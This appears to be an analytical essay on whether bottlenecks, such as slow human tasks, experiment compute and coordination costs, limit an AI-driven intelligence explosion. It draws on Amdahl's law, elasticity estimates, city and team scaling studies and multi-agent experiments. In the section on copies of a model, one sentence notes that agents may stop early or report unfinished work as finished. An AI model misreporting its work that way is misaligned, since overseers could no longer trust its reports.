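In the model of design complexity, a technology improves only as fast as its hardest component. Slow tasks limit research projects in a similar way. A project involves choosing a question, writing code, running experiments and checking the results, and AI is unlikely to speed up all of these equally. As some tasks get faster, the ones that stay slow take up a growing share of the project's time.

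The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, which speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. Suppose a job takes one day, and a new tool makes a share s of the work q times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so the job now takes (1 − s) + s/q of a day, and

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/q)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If a job takes a day and 90% of the work becomes ten times as fast, the job then takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of a day, which is 5.3 times as fast. The remaining 10% of the work now takes more than half the time. Making the 90% a hundred times as fast would make the whole job only 9.2 times as fast, and no speedup of that 90% could make the job more than ten times as fast.

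Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, but people tend to change the job when they get better tools. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that users of faster machines run bigger problems, in which the part that speeds up is a larger share of the work. An AI company could likewise favour research questions that need a lot of thought and few experiments.

### When one task can partly replace another

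Even within one project, more of one task can often make up for less of another. A researcher who can run only ten experiments can spend longer designing them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is near 0, a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. When it is between 0 and 1, extra work on one task partly makes up for a shortage of another, but every task remains essential. When it is above 1, a plentiful task can replace a scarce one entirely.

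Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses σ to calculate how far AI can raise research output while people still have to do some of the tasks. If rᵢ is the amount of work that goes into task i, research output is

R = (average of rᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so a task with an enormous rᵢ adds almost nothing to the average. Now suppose AI does a share s of the tasks in unlimited quantity. Those tasks drop out of the average. The company's L researchers all move to the remaining tasks, which get L/(1−s) each, and

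R = [(1−s) × (L/(1−s))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Without AI, R equals L, so AI can multiply research output by at most (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)). For σ near 0 this is 1/(1−s), the same limit as in Amdahl's law. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 10 when σ is near 0 and about 370 when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value.

However, no company has unlimited AI labour. The table applies Tadepalli's full formula to AI workforces that can do 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much work as a company's human researchers. It gives the factor by which research output rises if AI can do 90% of the tasks.

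| σ | 10 times as much AI labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 11 | 68 | 210 | 370 |
| 0.83 | 11 | 82 | 530 | 760,000 |

With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, σ hardly matters, because output can't grow by a larger factor than total labour. With a thousand times as much, output could rise anywhere from 10-fold to 530-fold, depending on σ.

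Tadepalli reports that no estimate of this σ exists. He took 0.61 from a model of automation by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and he considered values from 0 to 0.83. Similar models use 0.5 and 0.67. These models all draw on studies of how easily machines replace workers in the economy as a whole, so their values are educated guesses when applied to AI research.

The value of σ also affects how long growth can accelerate. When AI does all the research, the growth exponent is 1 + λ − β. If people still do some of the tasks, doubling AI labour less than doubles research output, so we multiply λ by the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in AI labour. With σ at 0.61 and AI doing 90% of the tasks, this multiplier is 0.89 when AI labour is ten times human labour, 0.66 at a hundred times and 0.31 at a thousand times.

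In the first section's invented case of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the growth exponent was 1.2. It now falls to 1.14, then to just under 1 and 0.78. Growth would stop accelerating once AI labour reached about a hundred times human labour, unless AI also took over more of the tasks. Cunningham and colleagues warn of such growth spurts, in which acceleration sustains itself for a while but ends when some input becomes scarce.

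The ceiling rises quickly as AI takes over more tasks. Each time the share of tasks that only people can do halves, the ceiling doubles if σ is near 0 and rises about sixfold if σ is 0.61. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration lasts only if this share shrinks fast enough and AI labour keeps getting more efficient.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists call the tasks that hold back output weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures their effect on the US economy. In their model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine costs the same as a person, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by what Jones and Tonetti estimate is 3 percentage points a year or more. They calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in private business up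 to 2023 would not have happened.

The researchers asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". Their general point doesn't depend on the exact figure. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks adds less and less growth, and most growth comes from extending machines to new tasks.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with machines also taking over the work of having ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income reaches infinity around 2060. Even then, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

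Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts, because economists treat these links as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of the reasoning but expects automation to come earlier, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year in 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

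The slow pace of these simulations applies only partly to an AI company. An economy includes harvesting crops and caring for patients, while AI research happens mostly on computers, so a company might automate its last research task decades before the economy automates its last job. The smooth transition also depends on machines overtaking people gradually. If a new AI model could do a task at a hundredth of a person's cost on the day of its release, switching from people to the model would itself bring a large gain.

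### Whether AI research has to wait for experiments

Computing power for experiments is also a weak link in AI research, separate from any human task. A million AI researchers might have excellent ideas and still have to wait for chips to test them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate a σ for this exchange between researchers' work and computing power for experiments. They first work out what would follow from each value on a fixed stock of chips:

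- If σ is above 1, thinking can replace experiments, and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, only part of λ counts. When thinking and computing power matter equally, λ has to be more than twice β.
- If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion without any help from AI.

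To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded to prices. A company that wants to do its research cheaply will buy more computing power per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of computing:

ln(computing power per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

If wages double relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using four times as much computing power per researcher, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers and computing prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would mean that thinking can easily replace experiments.

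They then allowed for the growth of the models. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the leading ones, the relevant measure is the number of such large experiments a company can run, which is proportional to the computing power for research divided by the computing power for training the leading models. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

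The two estimates conflict because, relative to wages, the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As calculations got much cheaper, companies bought far more of them per researcher, as if they were replacing people with computing. Large experiments got more expensive because the leading models grew so fast, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as if they couldn't do without them.

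Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing power for research, so they applied a single ratio to every company in every year, based on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

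The first estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, and calculating computing prices differently gives 0.89. The paper describes the results of its checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89, unlike the first estimate, is below 1, where the bottleneck holds.

The limit that chips place on AI research depends heavily on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. A fixed advantage in extrapolation raises the limit only once, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would keep raising it.

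Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so his ceiling applies only to the thinking part of research. Cunningham and colleagues add that data could run short, as could computing power for running the AI researchers or training their successors. One argument they note against a data bottleneck is that most progress in algorithms lets models get more out of the same data.

### What happened to software developers

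The best field evidence so far comes from programming, because AI has transformed some stages of it and barely touched others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared the two over the following 30 weeks.

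The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after developers began using two kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and agents that write code under a person's supervision.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
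| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Adding autonomous agents brings the combined effect to 180% for commits but only 30% for releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute none of the increase in releases to these agents because they can't publish a release. The 30% may therefore be somewhat too low. The figure for commits may be too high, because people often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. Under the same study design, developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, made 23% more commits.

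Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They fitted it to the autocomplete figures and got a σ of 0.25. The fit is suggestive at best, since they fitted two parameters to only five numbers and call the model highly stylised. With their values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, no more than autocomplete already does. Supervised agents raised releases by more, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

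Their σ describes how code and human effort combine over a few months, and the long-run effect of AI could be much larger. One reason is that their calculation holds human effort at each stage fixed. In Tadepalli's model, if AI takes over a share s of the tasks and nobody moves to the remaining ones, the ceiling is (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). With 90% of the tasks automated and a σ of 0.25, this is 2.2, compared with 22 once everyone has moved. If σ is near 0 and nobody moves, there is almost no gain. Developers who write less code can review more of it, but a team may need more than 30 weeks to reorganise around this.

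More app releases didn't lead to more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly the same. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time for apps than before. The second explanation would matter less for AI research, because an AI company is the main user of its own research tools.

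*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company that introduced a "2x mandate" for its developers. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests, and the total rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If each pull request had still needed as much human review as before, and reviewers had worked at the same pace, output could have grown only 1.5-fold.

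The company avoided this limit mostly by giving people less to review. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Later, the company let AI approve some changes automatically. These changes raised s, because AI took over part of the slow task. Review was still slow where people did it, and pull requests written by AI took 22% longer from start to finish than others. Someone who saw only the numbers of reviewers and pull requests might miss this and conclude that σ is high and that reviewers don't matter much. A count of pull requests also doesn't show whether the AI reviewers missed faults that people would have caught.

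### Whether AI can remove its own bottlenecks

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that bottlenecks will prevent an intelligence explosion. He wrote that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts begin to hold it back. His main example was science, which produces better tools for doing science. The number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown exponentially, but in his view scientific progress has been roughly linear.

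The example is weaker than it looks because whether progress is linear depends on how it is measured, as with chess ratings. The human economy is also a self-improving system with many bottlenecks, yet its growth sped up over the long run. So bottlenecks can slow a feedback loop without preventing acceleration.

Bottlenecks can also disappear when AI takes over the slow tasks, as happened with part of code review. Demirer and colleagues see the same trend across generations of tools. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, while later agents also prepare pull requests. They expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow if this continues.

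Tadepalli estimates how fast the remaining human work might shrink. He combines METR's time horizon with data on how long tasks take people, and finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do 10% of the work, one doubling would leave them 4%, and a second would leave them 1.6%.

This estimate relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and other choices of data and cut-off give estimates from 30% to 73%. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. Deciding what is worth studying has neither, so it may remain a human task for much longer than the trend suggests.

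Chollet's argument is stronger for bottlenecks that more thinking can't remove. An AI can learn to review code, but it can't finish a training run without computing power. Better algorithms might reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but if researchers use the savings to build larger models, the number of large experiments stays the same.

Even a speed-up with a firm ceiling could be very large. If σ is near 0, AI does 90% of the tasks, and the company has plenty of AI labour and enough chips for its experiments, research output rises tenfold. With λ at 0.6, progress becomes about four times as fast at first, so progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace would take two and a half. If AI did 99% of the tasks, the same progress would take less than eight months. Neither case requires self-sustaining acceleration. But if experiments also had to rise in proportion, the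 company would need enough chips to run 10 times as many in the first case and 100 times as many in the second.

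## How output changes with the size of cities, firms, teams and groups of AI agents

In the last example, ten times as much research output made progress only about four times as fast, because the duplication exponent λ was 0.6. That value was invented, and small changes in it have large effects. With a difficulty exponent β of 0.4, growth accelerates if λ is 0.6 but not if it is 0.3.

Researchers have measured how total output changes with size in cities and software teams. The scaling exponents they found range from about 0.14 to 1.34, so whether an intelligence explosion looks likely could depend on which evidence we use.

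### Cities

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected data on hundreds of cities, mostly in the United States, with some from China and Europe. They fitted a power law to each quantity:

Y = Y₀ × N^b

N is the city's population, Y is a yearly total such as wages or patents, and Y₀ is a constant.

| Quantity | Exponent b | Change per head when population doubles |
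|---|---|---|
| Private research jobs, US | 1.34 | +27% |
| New patents, US | 1.27 | +21% |
| New AIDS cases, US | 1.23 | +17% |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | +12% |
| Economic output, China | 1.15 | +11% |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | +9% |
| Housing, US | 1.00 | none |
| Length of electrical cables, Germany | 0.87 | −9% |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 | −15% |

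With an exponent of 1.15, doubling a city's population multiplies its total output by 2^1.15, or about 2.22, so output per resident rises by 11%. A city a hundred times larger has about twice the output per resident.

*A model of urban scaling laws based on distance dependent interactions* develops the usual explanation, which is that people who live close together meet more often and so spread more ideas and more diseases. Larger cities also need less road and cable per person, because more people share each kilometre.

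The exponent of 1.27 for patents compares patents with residents, and big cities have more researchers per resident. Private research jobs rise with an exponent of 1.34, so patents per research worker fall by about 5% each time a city's population doubles. Dividing the two exponents suggests that 1% more researchers comes with about 0.95% more patents. Using the number of inventors (exponent 1.25) instead of research jobs gives 1.02%. This calculation is rough, because the figures for jobs and patents cover different years and slightly different sets of cities, but it suggests a λ near 1 rather than 1.27. Even that may be too high for a whole country, because a comparison of cities doesn't show when research in one city repeats work in another.

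Bettencourt and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithms of city population and output. City size accounts for 96% of the variation in total wages, but total wages would rise with population even if pay were the same everywhere. The published exponents and quality of fit imply that size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in wages per head, and a tenth of the variation in patents per head. So even if the average gain from size is real, it is a poor predictor of output per head in any particular city.

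The exponents also depend on where a city's boundary is drawn. Bettencourt and colleagues mostly used labour markets, which include the surrounding places from which many people commute. According to *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum*, widening the boundary to include thinly populated outskirts often raises exponents that were below 1 closer to 1. This makes the savings from sharing roads and pipes look smaller, although the city itself hasn't changed. Anyone measuring the size of an AI company would similarly have to choose whether to count only the agents working on a problem or also those waiting for chips.

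### A singularity for cities

Bettencourt and colleagues turned the scaling law into a forecast of growth. They assumed that a city spends its output on keeping its present residents and adding new ones. If u is the yearly cost of keeping one resident and v is the cost of adding one, then

dN/dt = (Y₀/v) × N^b − (u/v) × N

If b is below 1, upkeep eventually uses up all the output and the population levels off, much as an animal stops growing. If b is above 1 and the city starts large enough to produce more than its upkeep requires, the population grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity at a finite date. Without upkeep, this is the familiar growth equation with r = b, and at b = 1.15 each doubling takes 90% as long as the last.

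Bettencourt and colleagues expect resources to run short before the singular date, after which the city stagnates or collapses. A major innovation can prevent this by changing the constants and starting a new cycle of growth. But the next cycle starts with a larger population, so it reaches its singular date sooner. They estimate that a city of a million would reach that date in roughly 50 years. With an exponent of 1.15, a city of ten million would reach it in about 35 years. To keep growing, a city needs major innovations at ever shorter intervals. They found that New York had spells of accelerating growth separated by brief slowdowns, and that these spells became shorter as the city grew.

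The equation requires large cities to grow by a higher percentage than small ones. At b = 1.15 and without upkeep, a city a hundred times larger would grow twice as fast. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (Musso, Rybski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether large cities grow faster, using satellite images from 1975 to 2025 and US census records from 1850 to 2020, with the same definition of a city throughout. Large cities grew fastest while a country was still urbanising, but later, cities of all sizes grew at similar rates.

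Equal percentage growth corresponds to r = 1, even if wages still rise with an exponent of 1.12. A large city's extra output evidently doesn't turn into extra residents as it does in the equation. Housing may be one reason, since Bettencourt and colleagues found that housing costs rise with city size about as much as wealth does. As with world population, the feedback loop is weakest at the step from output to people. For an AI company, the corresponding step is from better research to more AI researchers, and an exponent for research output alone doesn't measure the strength of that step.

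The exponents in the table come from comparing many cities in a single year, not from following one city as it grows. Boston is more productive than a small town partly because of its universities and its history, and a small town wouldn't acquire either by doubling in size. Similarly, large AI companies may do more research per person because they have better staff and more chips, and a small company wouldn't gain the same advantage by hiring alone.

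### Firms

Bettencourt and colleagues thought their conclusions very likely applied to companies too. But companies can adjust their size much more easily than cities. If a firm becomes less productive as it grows, its managers can stop hiring or split it into divisions, so most large firms are ones that cope well with being large. A comparison of firms may therefore show little loss of productivity with size, even if doubling the size of a typical firm would be disastrous.

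Software companies are a close comparison for AI research. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) summarises a study of industry projects that measured output by what the finished program could do. The study found no statistically reliable gain or loss from scale in most cases, though Java projects showed gains and projects in PL/I, an old programming language, showed losses. The paper also summarises two reviews, of 121 and 99 publications, which both conclude that larger teams are somewhat less productive. None of this suggests that a software company gains from size as a city does.

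*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends studying groups of AI agents as if they were growing firms, by comparing what one more agent adds with what it costs. This is a sensible test because a group of 100 agents may produce far more than one agent even if the last 50 contributed nothing.

### Open-source teams: two opposite answers

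Open-source software projects publish their code along with a record of who changed what and when. In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014), Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi used these records to study 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. For every five-day period, they counted the commits (saved sets of changes) and the developers who made at least one.

On average, the number of commits rose in proportion to the number of active developers raised to the power of 4/3, so twice as many developers made 2.5 times as many commits. For the Apache web server, the exponent was 1.5, so twice as many developers made 2.8 times as many commits.

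Sornette and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that commits trigger further commits, for example when somebody notices a fault in new code and fixes it. This raises output disproportionately if each commit triggers about one more on average, the same threshold as in an epidemic. The other is that a few developers do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the share of developers with more than x commits falls as x^(−μ), with μ below 1, total output rises as the number of developers to the power of 1/μ.

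Their theory combines the two causes and predicts an exponent of 1/μ. For Apache, they measured μ at 0.92, which predicts an exponent of 1.09, far below the 1.5 they observed. They also acknowledge that they studied successful projects, where cooperation may have worked unusually well.

Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer published the opposite result in 2016. They studied 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 developers, and found that output per person fell as teams grew. Doubling the team lowered commits per member by about 41% and the amount of code changed per member by about 45%. The exponents for total output are therefore only 0.25 for commits and 0.14 for code changed. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) compares the two studies.

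Maillart and Sornette think the choice of projects explains much of the disagreement. Of their 164 projects, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors. The gain from size faded in larger projects, and the exponent was around 1 or less above 30 to 50 active developers.

Most of the disagreement comes from the methods rather than the projects. Gut and Goldman tested this by applying each method to the other group's projects. If the projects explained the disagreement, large projects should have shown losses under either method. But with Sornette's method, 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects showed gains from size, and with Scholtes's method, 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's group showed losses.

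One important difference between the studies is how they define a team. Sornette and colleagues counted people who had made a commit in the same five days. Scholtes and colleagues compared a week's output with the number of people who had made a commit in the previous 295 days. Suppose that number is 100 for some project, and 10 of those people make 30 commits this week. A year later, the number has risen to 200 because 100 more people have each contributed once and left, and 12 people make 36 commits in a week. Under the first definition, the team and its output both grew by 20%, which gives an exponent of 1. Under the second, the team doubled while output grew by 20%, which gives an exponent of 0.26, even though the people active each week still average three commits each.

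The short window has a separate problem, because before a release more developers turn up and each of them also works harder. Output per person is then higher in weeks with more people, even if none of them helped the others.

Gut and Goldman found two further distortions. To reproduce Sornette's results, they had to leave out all periods in which the slope was not clearly different from zero, which removes many low exponents and keeps the high ones. Restoring the missing periods lowered the exponents by 15% on average, which would take 4/3 down to about 1.14. Scholtes's method has the opposite bias. Many projects begin on GitHub when one or two people upload code written earlier, so a tiny team seems to produce a huge amount of code in its first weeks. After Gut and Goldman removed the first 330 days, the number of projects showing gains rose from 29 to 76.

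Even with both corrections, Sornette's method finds gains in about 85% of projects and Scholtes's method in about 37%. Some of the remaining difference must come from how each method defines a team. For AI research, the long window is more relevant if idle agents still cost money or slow down the others, and the short window if a company can switch idle agents off.

Gote (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, separated the projects by team size. According to Gut and Goldman's summary, teams with fewer than 20 people became slightly more productive as they grew, while larger teams became less productive. Productivity was also lower when developers more often had to change other people's code. One would expect such changes to be more common in larger teams, since each developer has written a smaller share of the code.

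### When more workers reduce output

Adding workers to a group can reduce its output, which a power law with an exponent between 0 and 1 can't describe because it always rises. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need help from the people already working on the project, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

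Neil Gunther, who studies the performance of computer systems, extended Amdahl's law in 1993 to allow for such losses. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008) gives the formula for the output of N processors relative to one, which can also serve as a model of N workers:

output = N / (1 + a(N−1) + cN(N−1))

The first cost, a, is time lost in queues for something that all workers share, such as a computer or a manager's attention. The second cost, c, is the time they spend keeping their work consistent with one another's. It multiplies N(N−1) because each of N workers may have to keep up with N−1 others. If c is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law and output levels off at 1/a. If c is positive, output reaches a peak and then falls. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

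N* = √((1−a)/c)

If a is 0.02 and c is 0.0001, output peaks at √9,800, or about 99 workers, who together produce about 25 times as much as one worker (99/3.93). The last column below gives the percentage rise in output when the number of workers rises by 1%. This percentage is λ if output means research effort.

| Workers | Output, compared with one worker | λ at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
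| 10 | 8.4 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 0.33 |
| 99 | 25.2 | 0 |
| 200 | 22.3 | −0.34 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | −0.82 |

λ is constant in Jones's equation, but in this example it falls from almost 1 to below zero as workers are added. With β at 0.4, growth accelerates only while λ is above 0.4, which here means up to about 42 workers. A correct estimate of λ from a small laboratory could therefore still give a badly wrong forecast for one a hundred times larger.

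The values of a and c in this example are invented. A company can avoid the peak by dividing up the work. With these values, a single team of 200 produces 22 times as much as one worker, while ten separate teams of 20 together produce 141 times as much. This works only if the teams can solve their problems separately, and somebody still has to combine the results.

Gunther's law can't produce the exponents above 1 that Bettencourt and colleagues measured. *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) notes that the formula can imitate a gain from size when *a* is negative, but that it still never yields the fractional exponents of cities. The law describes people getting in one another's way but has no term for people giving one another ideas, and both happen in research groups.

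### What the exponents would mean for λ

None of these studies measures λ itself, which concerns advances in technology. The table shows how much the forecast would change if each exponent were the true λ. It uses the simple formula r = 1 + λ − β, with β set to 0.4.

| Evidence | Exponent | Growth exponent r |
|---|---|---|
| Commits and active developers (Sornette) | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Patents and city population (Bettencourt) | 1.27 | 1.87 |
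| Patents and private research jobs (from the same data) | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Commits and team members (Scholtes) | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Code changed and team members (Scholtes) | 0.14 | 0.74 |

If technology now doubles once a year, the first exponent puts the singular date about a year and a half away. The last two exponents give no singular date. The difference between the first and fourth rows depends largely on whether a developer who made one commit eight months ago still counts as a team member.

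The middle row is probably the most relevant, since it compares researchers with inventions. But it counts patents, many of which are worth very little. If twice as many researchers obtain twice as many patents but work on less important problems, λ is below 1. λ may also be lower for a sudden increase in AI labour. Cities built up their research workforces over decades, so each new laboratory could look for a problem that nobody else was working on, whereas a company that doubles its AI workforce overnight has to find twice as many useful problems immediately.

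### Measured groups of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can assign the same task to groups of different designs. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of group:

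- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together without checking them.
- In a centralised group, one agent divides up the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised group, the agents discuss the task among themselves.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator, but its members can also exchange messages directly.

They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which gave 260 combinations. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of group performed relative to a single agent.

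| Task | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Everyday office tasks | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

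In financial analysis, a single agent examined sources one at a time and ran out of steps before it had covered them all. A group could examine several kinds of source at once, and success rose from 35% to 63%. Making an object in Minecraft usually takes three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. The groups had separate agents research the recipe and check the materials, which the crafting agent could have quickly done itself. They spent much of their effort on messages between agents.

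Kim and colleagues gave single agents and groups the same total number of steps. Their experiment therefore shows whether dividing a fixed amount of work among several agents is better than giving it all to one, while λ concerns what happens when the total amount rises. A loss of 39% in this experiment means that the company would have done better to let one agent work for longer, not that adding agents reduces output by 39%. If one agent has already had all the time it can usefully spend, even a wasteful group may add something.

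Groups tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination usually did more harm than good when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. There were exceptions on both sides of that threshold. Single agents succeeded on 63% of office tasks, yet decentralised groups did slightly better. On web tasks, single agents succeeded only 32% of the time, yet groups of independent agents did much worse. The paper's statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results. It is better at ranking the designs, and correctly predicted the best one in 87% of cases not used to fit it.

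The paper reports that independent agents amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for centralised groups. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Failed tasks increased much less, by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. A checker reduces the effort wasted on extra work.

The newest models in the main experiment were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Better models may need less help on these tasks, but companies will also give them longer projects, which are easier to divide. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination, so small differences there mean little.

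*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built web applications. Each agent processed the least text in groups of about eight and more in larger groups, while the group's total kept rising. The paper describes the region around eight agents as the efficient range.

The experiment doesn't show that eight is the best size for a research group. Suppose a job requires W units of text in total, and each of n agents also processes k units for every agent in the group. Each agent then processes W/n + kn units, which is lowest when n = √(W/k). At that size, the group processes 2W units in total, half of them for coordination. A smaller group would process less text in total, and a larger one might still finish sooner. The experiment shows that coordination adds noticeable work even in small groups, but measuring λ would require knowing how much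 more, or how much sooner, the larger groups produced.

Kim and colleagues cite two other studies with conflicting results. In one, performance rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of agents grew, while the other found no universal pattern.

AI companies already run far larger numbers of agents. Anthropic reported about 30,000 running at the same time in September 2026. If they all worked on one project and Gunther's law applied with the values above, they would produce only a third as much as a single agent. Output would still be rising at that size only if c were below about one billionth. Most of the agents probably work on separate tasks and never exchange messages, so the total isn't evidence that 30,000 agents can cooperate.

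### Which costs copies of a model avoid

Copies of one model can avoid some of the problems that Brooks described. A new employee needs months to learn how a project works, whereas a company can give a new agent an experienced agent's notes in seconds. Agents don't leave for other firms and take their knowledge with them. Copies also use words in the same way, which should prevent some misunderstandings. Psychologists have found that people in large groups often make less effort, partly because they expect others to do the work. Agents have no obvious reason to save themselves effort, though they may still stop early or report unfinished work as finished.

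But copies are identical only when they start, because each then reads different files and gets different results. To know everything another agent has learned, an agent would have to read everything the other has read, and there would be little point in having two. Instead, agents must compress what they know into messages, and some of it gets lost. Kim and colleagues call this a coordination tax. Longer messages lose less but take longer to read. Better models might lower c by writing better summaries, but it is hard to see how c could reach zero while the agents depend on one another's work.

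Merging the work remains difficult for the same reason. If two agents change the same part of a program, someone has to decide how to combine the changes, even if each works perfectly on its own. A company can reduce such conflicts by dividing the program into parts that rarely affect one another. As with interdependent components in a complex design, this remedy is limited because some problems don't divide neatly.

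Copies of one AI model may be worse than people at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time, and three agents vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. If all copies share half of their errors, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time, however many vote. Human colleagues share mistakes too, especially if they had the same teachers, but they are less alike than copies of one model.

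Similar limits apply when copies estimate a quantity, such as how much a new training method will help. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then N copies are worth

N / (1 + ρ(N−1))

independent estimates. This is Gunther's formula with a = ρ and c = 0. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about 9.9 independent ones, and no number of copies is worth more than ten. The agents might never wait for one another or exchange a single message, and the benefit of numbers would still level off. A company could lower the correlation by using different models or giving each copy different information, but it would then lose part of the ease with which identical copies understand one another.

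The same similarity could limit new ideas. Large human groups benefit from the occasional person who is far more productive than the rest, which Sornette and colleagues propose as one cause of gains from size. A thousand copies of a model include no such outlier, but their results may still differ because language models' output is partly random. One lucky attempt in a thousand can be valuable if the company recognises it.

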